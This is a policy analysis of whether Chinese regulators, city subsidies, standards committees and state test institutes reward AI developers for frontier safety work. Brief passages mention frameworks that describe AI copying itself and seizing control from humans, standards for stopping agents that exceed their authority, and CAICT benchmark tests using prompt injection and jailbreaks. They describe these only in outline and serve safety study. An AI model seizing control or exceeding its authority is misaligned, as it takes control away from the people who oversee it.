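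This helps explain why Graylin and colleagues found in July 2026 that leading Chinese labs treat safety as a compliance obligation. Developers said they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Several added that labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners, though they were arguing against American chip restrictions and so had an interest in saying this. A lab with limited staff will work on content first if content questions, rather than weapons questions, decide whether its product can launch. Some companies do go further. Zhipu has said it uses a service from the internet company NetEase to assess dangerous capabilities before deployment, but there is no sign that this helped it with the CAC.

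The CAC has begun to look beyond political content. In April 2026, it and four other departments issued measures on AI services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that the measures cover safety from deployment to the end of the service. The December draft was also meant to keep users from becoming dependent on their chatbots. The measures took effect in July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), and one service of this kind was among the September and October filings. This widens the review to the wellbeing of individual users, but not to frontier risk.

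The best sign of interest in frontier risk is still TC260's non-binding 2025 framework. The CAC is not known to have approved, delayed or refused a model because of a loss-of-control test. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin, considers Shanghai AI Lab perhaps the most technically capable evaluator of frontier models in China. He sees little public evidence that the lab can demand access to a company's model before launch, or that its findings automatically influence approval.

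### Who gets through faster

GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that city officials in Beijing introduced one-on-one guidance for applicants and cut the average filing time from four months to two. By February 2026, they had helped 54 models through filing and 43 products through registration.

The CAC's Beijing office has set up four service stations where staff explain the rules, guide applicants and check draft documents before submission. Li Degang, a deputy director of the office, said in July that this had greatly shortened the process, and 北京发布's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底"* (2026) describes the help as free. Neither account mentions a safety pledge or extra testing as a condition, and the time savings seem to come from better paperwork. Beijing also plans to let the stations handle some registrations themselves, and to grade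 them each year on the number and quality of the products they register. That would give staff a reason to register more companies' products, regardless of what the companies had promised about frontier risk.

The closest link between safety work and filing is in Guangdong, where a joint laboratory for generative AI safety, founded in 2025, writes industry safety standards and supports the assessment of models for filing. In *场景够密，服务够近！备案大模型企业何以扎根广东* (2026), 南都大数据研究院 reports that filings clearly sped up after the laboratory opened, reaching 195 by September 2026. 邹 (2026) reports a total of 266 by December 4 in *广东备案大模型数量达266款，位居全国第二*. The phone maker Honor says it looks forward to helping build up the laboratory.

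A company that helped write the laboratory's standards might get its own model through the filing process sooner, but nobody has named one that did. The executives who praised the laboratory were speaking at its own event, and they mostly praised the convenience of having help nearby. Filings rose nationwide in the same period, and a rise in filings doesn't show that each applicant waited less.

The first approvals were the quickest known. The Measures took effect on August 15, 2023, and Asian Legal Business reports that eight companies and institutions, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, opened their models to the public late that month, though officials may have started examining the models earlier. Signing the AIIA's pledge can't explain the speed, because the pledge came 16 months later. Baidu, SenseTime and ByteDance's cloud subsidiary all went on to sign it. Prominent companies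 may be more likely both to get early approval and to be invited to sign.

Filings for phone AI allow a rough comparison between signatories of the 2024 pledge and other companies. *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应* (新京报, 2026) reports that on July 15, 2026, the CAC announced filings for on-device AI from Apple, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Samsung and ZTE together. Huawei had signed the pledge, but Apple and Samsung weren't among the original signatories.

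Apple was working with Baidu and Alibaba, according to *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026). Both companies have signed the safety commitments, which did not visibly help Apple get approved before the others. Application dates would allow a much better test, but they aren't public. Announcing rivals' approvals together also removes most of the advantage of finishing the review early.

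The totals show that companies don't need to sign the pledge to pass. The CAC's list has 1,245 filed services, and the pledge's 22 signatories would need an average of about 28 each to account for even half of them. Signatories might still get through faster than other companies, but no published figures show this.

Companies that sell filing help make bolder promises than officials do. ChinaTalk's writer contacted several on the shopping site Taobao, posing as a student startup with a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen model. One seller promised to write the documents in 15 working days, predicted about four months of review and offered a full refund if the CAC refused the application. Sellers also implied they knew the common reasons for rejection and how to smooth exchanges with officials. These are sales claims, and ChinaTalk doesn't report any seller suggesting that a safety pledge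 would help.

### Refusals and penalties

Guangzhou explains what companies should do if their application fails, and sellers offer refunds, so some applications clearly do fail. But the CAC's notices include only the number of successes, not how many models failed or how long the others waited, so outsiders can't compare the refusal rates of signatories and other companies.

Enforcement against companies that skip the procedure is better documented. On July 31, 2023, before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services because they lacked the necessary licenses. In April 2026, the CAC began a national campaign that made missing filings and registrations one of its first priorities. 朱 and 吕 report that in the first phase officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products for violations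 of all kinds.

Many companies seem to have responded. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counts 72 new filings in March and April, and 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 120 in May and June. Registrations grew even faster. There were 68 in May and June. 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 133 in July and August, and there were 224 in September and October. The campaign may not be the whole reason, because the number of AI products was also growing.

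朱 and 吕 also describe a case that ended mildly. A company had put a filed model into its own product without registering the product, thinking the model's filing covered it. Local officials disagreed and told the company to correct the problem. The lawyers mention no fine, but they don't connect the outcome to a pledge or a good safety record. In Beijing's part of the campaign, officials ordered 35 corrections and acted against 57 apps and 2,337 accounts, again with no indication that safety commitments affected their decisions.

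Zhipu would be a natural candidate for lenient treatment because it signed both the Seoul commitments and the AIIA's pledge. Yet when it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that regulators might not always find it compliant. According to The Star, the company wrote that this "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences". Companies tend to list even unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning doesn't show that officials treated Zhipu harshly. But it does suggest that Zhipu didn't count on its pledges to protect it.

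Self-driving car regulation shows how one company's accident can delay approvals for others. In March 2025, three university students died in a crash while using the assisted-driving mode of a Xiaomi car. Regulators then slowed approvals for the technology in general, including for other carmakers. If the CAC reacted to a serious AI accident in the same way, a careful developer would face delays because of a careless competitor's mistake. Developers would have a shared interest in preventing accidents, but none could earn a faster review by being careful on its own.

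### What a delay costs

Suppose a developer expects a new chatbot to earn 5 million yuan a month for 12 months, until competitors' models make it obsolete. A longer review doesn't postpone that date, so a four-month wait costs the developer 20 million yuan, a third of what the chatbot could have earned. Cutting the wait to two months saves 10 million yuan.

That gain equals the grant in the first section's example, so a safety commitment costing 2 million yuan would again have to raise the developer's chances by more than 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. A company earning 100 million yuan a month would gain 200 million from the same two months, so an increase of just over 1 percentage point would be enough. Unlike a fixed grant, speed is worth more to a company with a more valuable product. It could therefore influence the largest developers, who would hardly notice a city subsidy.

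Avoiding a refusal can be worth even more. ChinaTalk estimates that a failed application could stretch the process to a year. In the example, a year's delay would lose the firm all 60 million yuan of earnings, 40 million more than it would lose in an ordinary four-month wait. Lowering the chance of failure from 20 percent to 10 percent would therefore be worth 4 million yuan, even if the review were no faster.

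These figures probably overstate the loss for an established company, which can keep improving the model, sell it abroad or use it internally during the review. A startup has fewer options. One with enough cash for 12 months would spend a third of it during a four-month review, before any Chinese customer could pay.

Faster review would thus be a powerful reward, but local offices are already providing much of that speed without asking for safety commitments in return. When the average wait was four months, the CAC could offer a committed firm a head start of at most four months, worth 20 million yuan in the example. Beijing has since halved the average wait, so a faster review could now be worth at most 10 million yuan to the same firm.

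## Local government money for filed models

Beijing's service stations save companies time, and many cities and districts also pay money when a company completes a filing. Some goes to the developer and some to customers who choose its model. Officials publish the amounts and conditions, so we know much more about these payments than about how the CAC treats individual applicants.

### Awards to developers

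Chongqing has one of the simplest schemes. Its *“满天星”行动计划若干政策* (2025), which five city departments issued on December 25, offers 500,000 yuan to any company that completes a generative AI filing for the first time. The offer runs until the end of 2027. The only other condition is that a company eligible for a similar city payment gets only the larger of the two.

Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, has offered more. Under its June 2024 rules, which the trade news site Laoyaoba published in full, a company can get up to 1 million yuan for its first generative AI filing or up to 200,000 yuan for an entry in the CAC's algorithm registry. A company that does both can receive only the larger award.

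Haizhu also offers other subsidies to filed companies. A filed company that sets up a new subsidiary there can claim up to 60 percent of the subsidiary's office rent, capped at 800,000 yuan a year. It can also claim up to half of what it spends on running or optimizing its models, capped at 1.5 million yuan a year, though companies with revenue of at least 20 million yuan can claim this without a filing. The city and the district split the cost equally, and no model company can receive more than 10 million yuan a year in total. These amounts may have changed, because Global Trade Alert's *State aid to support the application of large-scale artificial intelligence models* (2026) records that Haizhu adopted new rules in March 2026. The new rules expire in March 2027.

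Hangzhou also pays up to 500,000 yuan, but its *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024) bases the amount on what the company spent on evaluating its model and related costs. In Shenzhen, Bao'an district's *推动人工智能赋能产业创新发展的若干措施* (2026) offers "certain support" for filed or registered models over three years, without naming a sum. Bao'an officials decide after a review, which would give them room to favor a company with a good safety record, though the text doesn't say they will.

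Other places give filed companies cheaper computing power. Zhuhai's draft *推动人工智能与机器人产业高质量发展若干措施* (2025) would refund up to 50 percent of a company's computing costs, or up to 60 percent if the company had a filing for generative AI or a deepfake algorithm. A company spending 5 million yuan a year on computing would get back up to 3 million instead of 2.5 million. The extra 500,000 yuan would match Chongqing's award and recur each year. But the draft caps the refund at 10 million yuan a year, so the filing would add nothing for a company spending 20 million or more.

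Beijing is less generous. Its *算力券政策申报说明* (2026) lets a company with a model newly filed or registered since January 1, 2026 recover up to 10 percent of the cost of renting computing power, capped at 300,000 yuan. Research institutes in the same program can get up to 30 million yuan for work on subjects such as agents and robotics, so the city evidently values that research far more than another filed model.

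### Subsidies that steer customers

Money from Beijing's model vouchers reaches developers indirectly, through customers who pay for a model and then claim part of the price back from the city. Under the city's *模型券奖励政策申报说明* (2024), schools, hospitals, and software, manufacturing and technology service companies could claim if the model they used had been filed with the CAC.

The 2024 voucher covered up to half of the first 1 million yuan a customer spent on using a model over the internet, a quarter of the next 4 million and a tenth of anything above that. It covered a smaller share for customers who installed a model on their own systems. Small purchases didn't qualify, and no company could receive more than 5 million yuan a year.

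A hospital that spends 3 million yuan on access to a filed model, for example, can get back 500,000 yuan on the first million and another 500,000 on the remaining 2 million, so it pays 2 million in total. A developer selling an equally good model without a filing would have to cut its price by a third to compete. The filed developer receives nothing from the city in this example, but if it has many customers, the price advantage may be worth far more than a one-time award.

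Beijing's economic development zone, known as E-Town, offered a similar voucher in 2026. According to 北京经济技术开发区's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026), customers could claim up to half the cost of a model, to a maximum of 5 million yuan a year. They had to attach proof of the filing, which they could get by searching the CAC's public list. The customer and the supplier also had to be independent of each other, so a developer couldn't collect the subsidy by selling to its own affiliate. The city's economy and information technology bureau, 北京市经济和信息化局, has a larger award for companies that put a model to work in an industry for the first time. It pays 15 percent of the money they receive for everything except hardware, up to 30 million yuan, and also requires a filed model.

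These conditions can require a filed model where the law does not. A hospital that uses a model only among its own staff generally doesn't need a filed one, and a developer that sells only to such customers may have no duty to file. If the developer files anyway so that its customers can claim vouchers, it gets a commercial reward for a voluntary step. This is the closest the local schemes come to the favor that outsiders hope exists, although the reward is for passing the CAC's review, which is mostly about content security.

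Hangzhou's compute vouchers offer a weaker version of the same incentive. Companies that build applications on a filed multimodal model (one that handles images or sound as well as text) can recover up to 30 percent of their computing costs, compared with 20 percent for ordinary users. But companies that use Chinese-made computing equipment also get up to 30 percent, so the filing makes no difference for them.

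Shanghai doesn't appear to require a filing for its subsidies. *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025) set aside 600 million yuan for compute vouchers and 300 million for model vouchers, which cover up to half of a customer's contract, to a maximum of 5 million yuan. Neither that document nor the city's call for applications, 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), lists filing as a condition. Applicants for model vouchers instead pledge to obey the laws on copyright, data security and personal information, and to use the model without endangering national security or public safety. Officials may still ask about filing when they review an application. Under the published terms, though, a Shanghai company could claim a subsidy for an unfiled model that it uses internally, which a Beijing company couldn't do.

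### What a small firm has left

ChinaTalk found that sellers on Taobao quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan for help with a generative AI filing. A company that received an award of 500,000 yuan would have 420,000 to 485,000 yuan left after paying for this help, so filing looks profitable in itself.

According to one seller, however, the fee covers the paperwork, and the company has to fix the model itself. Its engineers have to clean training data, run the test questions, retrain the model when it gives forbidden answers, and respond to officials' objections. In a hypothetical case, this takes two engineers four months, at 40,000 yuan a month each, plus 50,000 yuan of computing.

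| | With the cheapest help | With the most expensive help |
|---|---|---|
| Award | 500,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |
| Filing help | −15,000 | −80,000 |
| Engineers | −320,000 | −320,000 |
| Computing | −50,000 | −50,000 |
| Left over | 115,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan |

The company also has to spend this money before it knows whether it will pass. With a 20 percent chance of refusal, as in the earlier example, the expected award falls to 400,000 yuan. If the seller refunds its fee after a refusal, the expected cost of the most expensive help falls to 64,000 yuan, but the company still has to pay its engineers. It would then expect to lose 34,000 yuan, before counting any earnings from the launch.

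In Hangzhou, the award depends on a company's costs, so a company that passes may still receive no more than it spent. ChinaTalk adds that many local governments pay only first-time applicants, require a minimum model size or local incorporation, or make companies compete for the money. It concludes that relying on a subsidy to break even is risky for a small firm.

These awards matter much less to companies with a popular product. The developer in the previous section's example expected to earn 5 million yuan a month, so Chongqing's award would equal about three days of its earnings. It would file anyway so that it could launch.

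None of this money depends on frontier safety. Chongqing would pay the small firm the same 500,000 yuan whether or not it tested its model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

### Why local officials pay

Local AI policies reflect local leaders' interest in jobs and revenue. Chongqing's policy pays 20 million yuan to a software company whose workforce passes 10,000 for the first time, 40 times the award for filing a model. It also gives 6,000 yuan to each young person who takes a hard-to-fill job in the industry. When Haizhu announced its plans for large models in 2024, its revenue target for 2026 was more than 500 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Pazhou to further leverage AI big model* (2024).

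Tianhe, another district of Guangzhou, limits its subsidies for open-source platforms and computing centers to companies that register, pay taxes and report their statistics in the district, according to 广州市天河区科技工业和信息化局's *2025年天河区推进开源技术发展、打造公共智能算力中心支持申报指南* (2025).

Officials now report the number of filed models, among other figures, to their superiors and local legislatures. Tianhe district told its local congress in *关于天河区人工智能产业发展工作情况的报告* (2025) that 12 companies had filed 13 models there, and also gave figures for revenue and research spending. Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026) reports that the mayor, Yin Yong, cited the capital's lead in registered models in his annual work report. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial Application Scale* (2026) had already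 advertised that the city had more than 200 filed models, 30 percent of the national total.

Filings are also easy for cities to reward, because the CAC has already done the checking and a local official can confirm the result in a minute on a public list. An economic bureau would find it much harder to judge whether a company had properly tested its model for dangerous capabilities. If a trusted national body published a list of models that had passed such tests, cities could reward those models in the same way, and the existing schemes suggest that at least some would.

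### Payments for safety work

Some local money goes to safety research and testing, though mostly to organizations that provide these services to others. Shanghai's 2025 measures offer up to half the cost of platforms that serve the AI industry, to a maximum of 20 million yuan. Eligible work includes testing, safety governance in "frontier areas" of AI, product trials, and general technical research. "Frontier areas" refers to advanced fields of technology, and the measures don't mention weapons or loss of control, but a laboratory that tests for those dangers could plausibly qualify.

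E-Town offers a comparable award of up to 10 million yuan a year. 北京经济技术开发区's *2026年支持人工智能公共创新平台建设专项奖励办事指南* (2026) invites applications from platforms that draft standards, evaluate and certify products, advise on compliance and assess risks. Tianhe's report to the local congress also describes working with the city to bring in a specialist company to fill gaps in areas such as model safety.

A developer gets nothing from these programs just for testing its own model. It could still benefit if subsidized laboratories charged less for tests, which would make a safety commitment cheaper to keep.

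Local governments pay companies more directly for work on standards. Guangdong province offers up to 500,000 yuan to a company or institute that leads work on an international AI or robotics standard, 300,000 for a national standard and 150,000 for an industry one. Safety standards would qualify, but so would standards unrelated to safety, such as one for robot joints. Xiamen also supports companies that help write AI standards, because it wants more influence over standards for algorithms, chips, large models and robots (*厦门市进一步推动人工智能产业高质量发展若干措施*, 2026). That aim is industrial, although the work may also bring some safety expertise.

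Several schemes also exclude companies with bad records. E-Town won't pay model vouchers to an applicant that has had a major administrative penalty in the past three years. Haizhu's 2024 rules make some rent subsidies and growth awards conditional on honest operation and no "major safety accidents", a phrase that Chinese officials normally use for events such as fires and industrial accidents. It is unclear whether a serious AI incident would count. The *anquan* condition in Beijing's 2026 compute voucher applies to hardware, excluding equipment that national authorities have identified as a security hazard.

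### Tax relief and lighter penalties

No known Chinese law reduces a developer's taxes or penalties in return for work on frontier risk, and neither do the Chongqing, Hangzhou and Shanghai policies described here. A national AI law would be the obvious place to create such relief. Three groups of legal scholars, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the China University of Political Science and Law, and Nanjing University, have published drafts of one.

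AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the Nanjing draft, released in April 2026. The draft is 13 pages, less than half the length of the other two, and leaves most details to later regulations. It would prohibit some uses of AI, treat others as high-risk, and give developers, providers, deployers and users different duties. The newsletter's summary mentions no tax relief or lighter penalties for companies that do extra safety work. Even if one of the three drafts contained such a clause, companies could not claim anything under it because the drafts are only scholars' proposals.

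The prospects for a national AI law are uncertain. AI Safety in China notes that two state media articles opposed comprehensive legislation that April, one because conditions were "not ripe". But by July the NDRC was talking about speeding up work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree. Hangzhou and Xiamen released draft regulations on promoting the AI industry for public comment the same month, so a local incentive for safety work could arrive before a national one.

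## Seats on the committees that write AI safety standards

While a national AI law remains uncertain, technical standards contain many of the detailed safety requirements that Chinese developers have to follow. Companies help write those standards, so TC260 and MIIT could reward careful firms with a place in a drafting group, which would take almost no money or effort.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

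Chinese standards have different ranks. Associations can issue group standards, ministries can issue industry standards, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration issue national standards. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance says industry bodies can bring users and security companies together to write group standards, and even industry and national ones.

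The 2025 national standard on generative AI, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, lists the 31 safety risks and is officially voluntary. It began as a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024. A draft national standard went out for public comment that May. SAMR and the Standardization Administration issued the final version on April 25, 2025, and it took effect on November 1.

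SESEC explains that the 2024 document already set the standard for the safety assessment companies submit when they file with the CAC. The introduction to the final version also lists filing among its uses. No law punishes a company simply for ignoring a voluntary standard, but the CAC can refuse its filing, and then it can't launch.

An appendix to the full Chinese text explains how to test a model. Evaluators draw at least 1,000 questions from the company's question bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. They also ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. The appendix also confirms ChinaTalk's figure for blocked keywords.

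The question bank shows that the drafters cared most about discrimination and violations of "core socialist values". It must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in those two categories, but only 20 on each of the other 14. Of the minimum total of 1,130 questions, 850, or 75 percent, are about the 17 risks.

The 31 risks do not include help with weapons, help with cyberattacks, or loss of human control. A catch-all category covers content that other laws prohibit, and an evaluator could use it to fail a model for explaining how to make a pathogen. But the company's question bank does not have to include such a question.

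An early draft of the 2024 technical document mentioned long-term risks from AI, including deception and the production of biological weapons. Both the first draft and the final version of the national standard left these risks out. It isn't clear who wanted them removed, or why.

### Who wrote the 2025 standard

The standard lists 41 drafting organizations, of which 23 are companies and the rest are universities, laboratories and state institutes. China Media Project counts ten companies that are both drafters of the standard and signatories on the China AI Industry Alliance's list. Comparing the two lists supports that count, but the number depends on how one treats corporate groups.

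Baidu, DeepSeek, 01.AI, iFlytek, Ant Group, MiniMax and China Mobile each signed the safety commitments and helped draft standards under the same company name. Alibaba, Huawei and 360 each signed through one company and helped draft through another in the same group, bringing the total to ten. China Telecom's AI subsidiary also signed and its cybersecurity subsidiary helped draft, so a consistent count would be 11.

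The six signatories missing from the drafters' list are Tencent, Zhipu, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm and ByteDance's Volcano Engine. They may have contributed to the companion standards on training data and data annotation, released the same day. Twelve of the 23 companies on the list, including Lenovo, the video platform Kuaishou and the property platform Beike, weren't among the first signatories.

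### The two main venues

TC260 used to handle AI safety in a group that also covered subjects such as quantum computing. On March 20, 2026, it announced a dedicated AI Safety Working Group, WG9. Concordia AI reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the group. The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, CNCERT (the national cybersecurity emergency response center), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state center for evaluating information security.

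No company has a leadership post in WG9, but one vice-chair is Wei Kai of CAICT, the institute that collects the AIIA's safety pledges. If signing a pledge ever helps a company get a seat, it will probably be through CAICT, because CAICT knows which companies signed and which answered its requests for information. There is no sign yet that it has used that knowledge to choose drafters.

At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognizing each other's test results. TC260's priorities for 2026, published four days later, were more ordinary:

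- grading the security risks of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities
- services that imitate human interaction
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

Weapons and loss of control aren't on the list by name, though standards for agents and guardrails could partly cover them. If the maturity assessment grades companies on their safety work, officials could use the scores to favor the better ones.

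MIIT has its own AI standardization committee, with 41 members from research institutes, universities and companies, including Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Alibaba, SenseTime and the three big telecom operators, according to MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024). AI risk is the last of the eight areas it covers, after subjects such as datasets, hardware and large models. Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024) presents the committee as part of the effort to develop the industry.

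All five AI companies that MLex named also signed the AIIA's pledge. But MLex reported on the committee eight days before the pledge came out, so their seats can't have been a reward for signing unless somebody had promised the seats in advance. Tencent and SenseTime had seats on the committee but weren't on the 2025 standard's list of drafters, so their absence from that list doesn't show that they were out of favor.

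Seats are also not very scarce. An MIIT vice minister said in August 2026 that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards (Xinhua, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026), so a large company that misses one drafting group can try to join another.

### From the framework to the standards

TC260 has also published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, one each September since 2024. The framework is guidance that describes risks and suggests how to deal with them, and it covers frontier risk much more fully than the 2025 standard does.

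| Document | Date | Status | Treatment of frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Guidance | Covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Generative AI standard | April 2025 | Voluntary, but used in filing | Names none of these among its 31 risks |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Guidance | Adds detail on weapons and ways to shut systems down |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Pays closer attention to agents and AI in physical machines |

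TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also described AI that copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. It recommended keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold. The CAC's filing procedure still has no such threshold.

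*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes three additions in version 2.0: a warning that terrorists could get weapons knowledge through AI systems that retrieve information, a suggestion to use "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations, and a way of grading risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. Ten days after version 2.0 was released, TC260 invited organizations to help turn the grading system into a formal standard. Grading was still on TC260's list of priorities the following April.

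Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States does with its own voluntary guidance. This has been true for some subjects. In January 2025, TC260 published a plan for the standards it needed to carry out version 1.0, and by October some of those on labeling AI-made content were in force. Work on agents is also moving quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment* (2026) records guidelines, dated July 1, for organizations that deploy or use agents.

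Standards for weapons and loss-of-control risks have developed much more slowly. The standard came out seven months after version 1.0 described both risks, but it contains no test for either. One reason may be that officials don't consider loss of control urgent. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Sheehan and Singer also point out that the science of measuring such risks is immature everywhere, which makes it hard for a regulator to set a pass mark.

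TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, 2026, under the CAC's guidance and with help from companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says the framework isn't mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the institutes that drafted the framework, told state television that its evaluation system combines companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

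Spot checks would let officials see what companies actually do. But Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology center, told the same program that China still lacks routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails. Until those tests exist, the CAC will have trouble telling which companies have built good guardrails.

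### What a company gains from a seat

The most obvious benefit is influence over the text, because small differences in wording matter a great deal to the companies that have to comply. For example, the 2025 standard requires a chatbot's provider to tell users about its limitations but only recommends disclosing which foundation model it runs on, and evaluators treat this disclosure as optional. That might suit a company that has built its product on a rival's model. The standard also has a section on AI that runs on users' devices, which would interest Huawei, Lenovo and OPPO, three groups that all helped with the drafting.

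The published list doesn't show who proposed what, so neither example proves that a company changed the text. The best-documented case of companies influencing the rules is the CAC's 2023 draft, which was softened when companies lobbied, and they didn't need a seat on a standards committee to do so.

Drafters also learn about requirements early. SAMR issued the standard in April 2025, but TC260 didn't post it on its website until June 30, about nine weeks later. Companies in the drafting group presumably knew the wording by April and had six months to prepare before it took effect, while a company that waited for the website had four. The advantage was probably smaller than two months, since copies were circulating in May and companies could see roughly what to expect from the earlier drafts.

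The third benefit is being credited by name in the preface, which lists every drafting organization and more than 80 individuals. Companies evidently value this credit. BestHub's *China Issues First National Standard on Generative AI Service Security* reposts an article from Ant Group, which advertises its role as a primary contributor that "deeply participated" in drafting national standards. A company that leads work on a standard can also receive a subsidy in places such as Guangdong.

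Contact with officials is perhaps the most valuable benefit of a committee seat, and there is fairly good evidence that it happens. TC260's January 2026 draft guide on AI application security credits Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group and Volcano Engine alongside the CAC's data and technology center. One of the individual drafters is named Wang Zhiwei and is almost certainly the official from that center who later appeared on state television. Someone named Zhang Zhen also helped draft the 2025 standard, and CNCERT's Zhang Zhen is now a vice-chair of WG9.

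Engineers from these companies therefore work with people close to the regulator, and can ask them what a vague phrase means or which problems worry officials. That should help the companies prepare better filings. Whether it also gets them faster approval or gentler treatment is unknown.

### Do careful companies get the seats?

Neither the standard's preface nor the reports on MIIT's committee explain how the organizers chose companies. TC260's open call for the risk-grading standard suggests that companies often have to volunteer, which favors those that can spare engineers for months of meetings. Sheehan and Singer don't mention a good safety record as a condition.

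Zhipu is the clearest case of a company that made safety commitments but was left off the list. It had signed both the AIIA's pledge and the Seoul commitments, the latter while the standard was open for comment. If drafting seats rewarded such promises, Zhipu should have been among the first to get one. NetEase, whose service Zhipu uses to assess dangerous capabilities, got a seat through its enterprise subsidiary. Beike, known mostly for selling and renting homes, also got one.

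MiniMax, by contrast, helped draft the standard and had joined the Seoul commitments by February 2025, according to MLex (2025). But work on the standard had been under way for about a year by then. The public draft of May 2024 left the list of drafters blank, so it remains possible that MiniMax joined the drafting late. Even so, one company with a seat and one without is hardly evidence of a preference for Seoul signatories.

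Past trouble with regulators didn't keep companies out either. Alibaba and Ant Group, the most famous targets of the technology crackdown, both helped write the standard. Their offenses had nothing to do with AI safety, so their participation shows only that officials don't exclude companies for unrelated offenses.

A favored company with a demonstrably poor record on frontier safety is harder to find, because little comparable information existed when the standard was drafted. The signatories made their first disclosures in July 2025, three months after SAMR issued the standard. Officials choosing drafters would have had to judge frontier safety from what companies told them privately, or ignore it. ChinaTalk found that officials hardly react when leading companies do badly on frontier safety tests, which makes it more likely that those choosing drafters ignored the issue.

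Size explains many of the seats, including those of Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and China Mobile. Technical expertise seems to help explain the seats of smaller companies, such as the cybersecurity companies 360, Sangfor and Topsec, and RealAI, which specializes in AI security. A developer that builds a strong security team may therefore improve its chances of a seat, even if signing a safety pledge doesn't. That would indirectly reward safety work, although the team might work only on content filters.

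### Learning by drafting

A company's motives for joining a drafting group may not matter very much, however. To write a test, its engineers have to think about how a model can fail and how an outsider would notice. They also spend time with people who know more about the subject. China Media Project notes that two scientists who had co-authored a paper on international AI safety gave input on the 2025 standard. A company might send its staff to gain influence, but they could return with a better understanding of safety and argue for it internally.

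Helping to draft standards seems likely to improve a company's safety skills to some degree, though no one has studied the participating companies before and after. How much it helps with frontier risk depends on what the engineers are drafting. Those who worked on the 2025 standard will have become better at building question banks, filtering training data and balancing refusals against helpful answers. Some of that carries over, because a company that can test a model on 2,000 questions about political content every month can also test it on 2,000 about pathogens. But it would need biologists to write the questions and judge the answers, and the standard gives it no reason to hire them.

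Engineers should learn more relevant skills from WG9's work on agents and guardrails. To help write a standard for stopping an agent that exceeds its authority, they have to work out how to detect the problem, when to cut the agent off and how to check that the cutoff works. Those skills would help prevent loss of control even if their company had joined only to protect its products from an inconvenient rule.

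## Safety tests run by state institutes

Officials can reward a company for building a safer model only if they know which models are safer. Several state institutes now run tests that might show this. The longest-running program is the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT operates with the AIIA.

### What CAICT asks the models

CAICT released its first results in April 2024. By August, the benchmark had 400,000 Chinese-language questions using text, images and video, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. One group of questions, "bottom lines and red lines", covered politically sensitive and illegal content. Another covered leaks of personal and corporate data. The rest covered social ethics, including discrimination, insults, public morality and health.

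The ethics questions also included tests for "anti-human inclinations" and "appeals for rights". It is unclear whether CAICT wanted to find models that might act against people, or only models that might convince users they had feelings. The translation of "appeals for rights" is also uncertain, because the Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* translates the phrase as "appeal for power", which would bring the test much closer to one for loss of control.

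In August 2024, CAICT added attacks to the benchmark's plain questions. Testers could now use prompt injection, which slips hostile instructions into a model's input, or jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards. By January 2026, the benchmark had more than 30 partner organizations, over 20 attack methods and more than a million test items, according to CAICT's research report.

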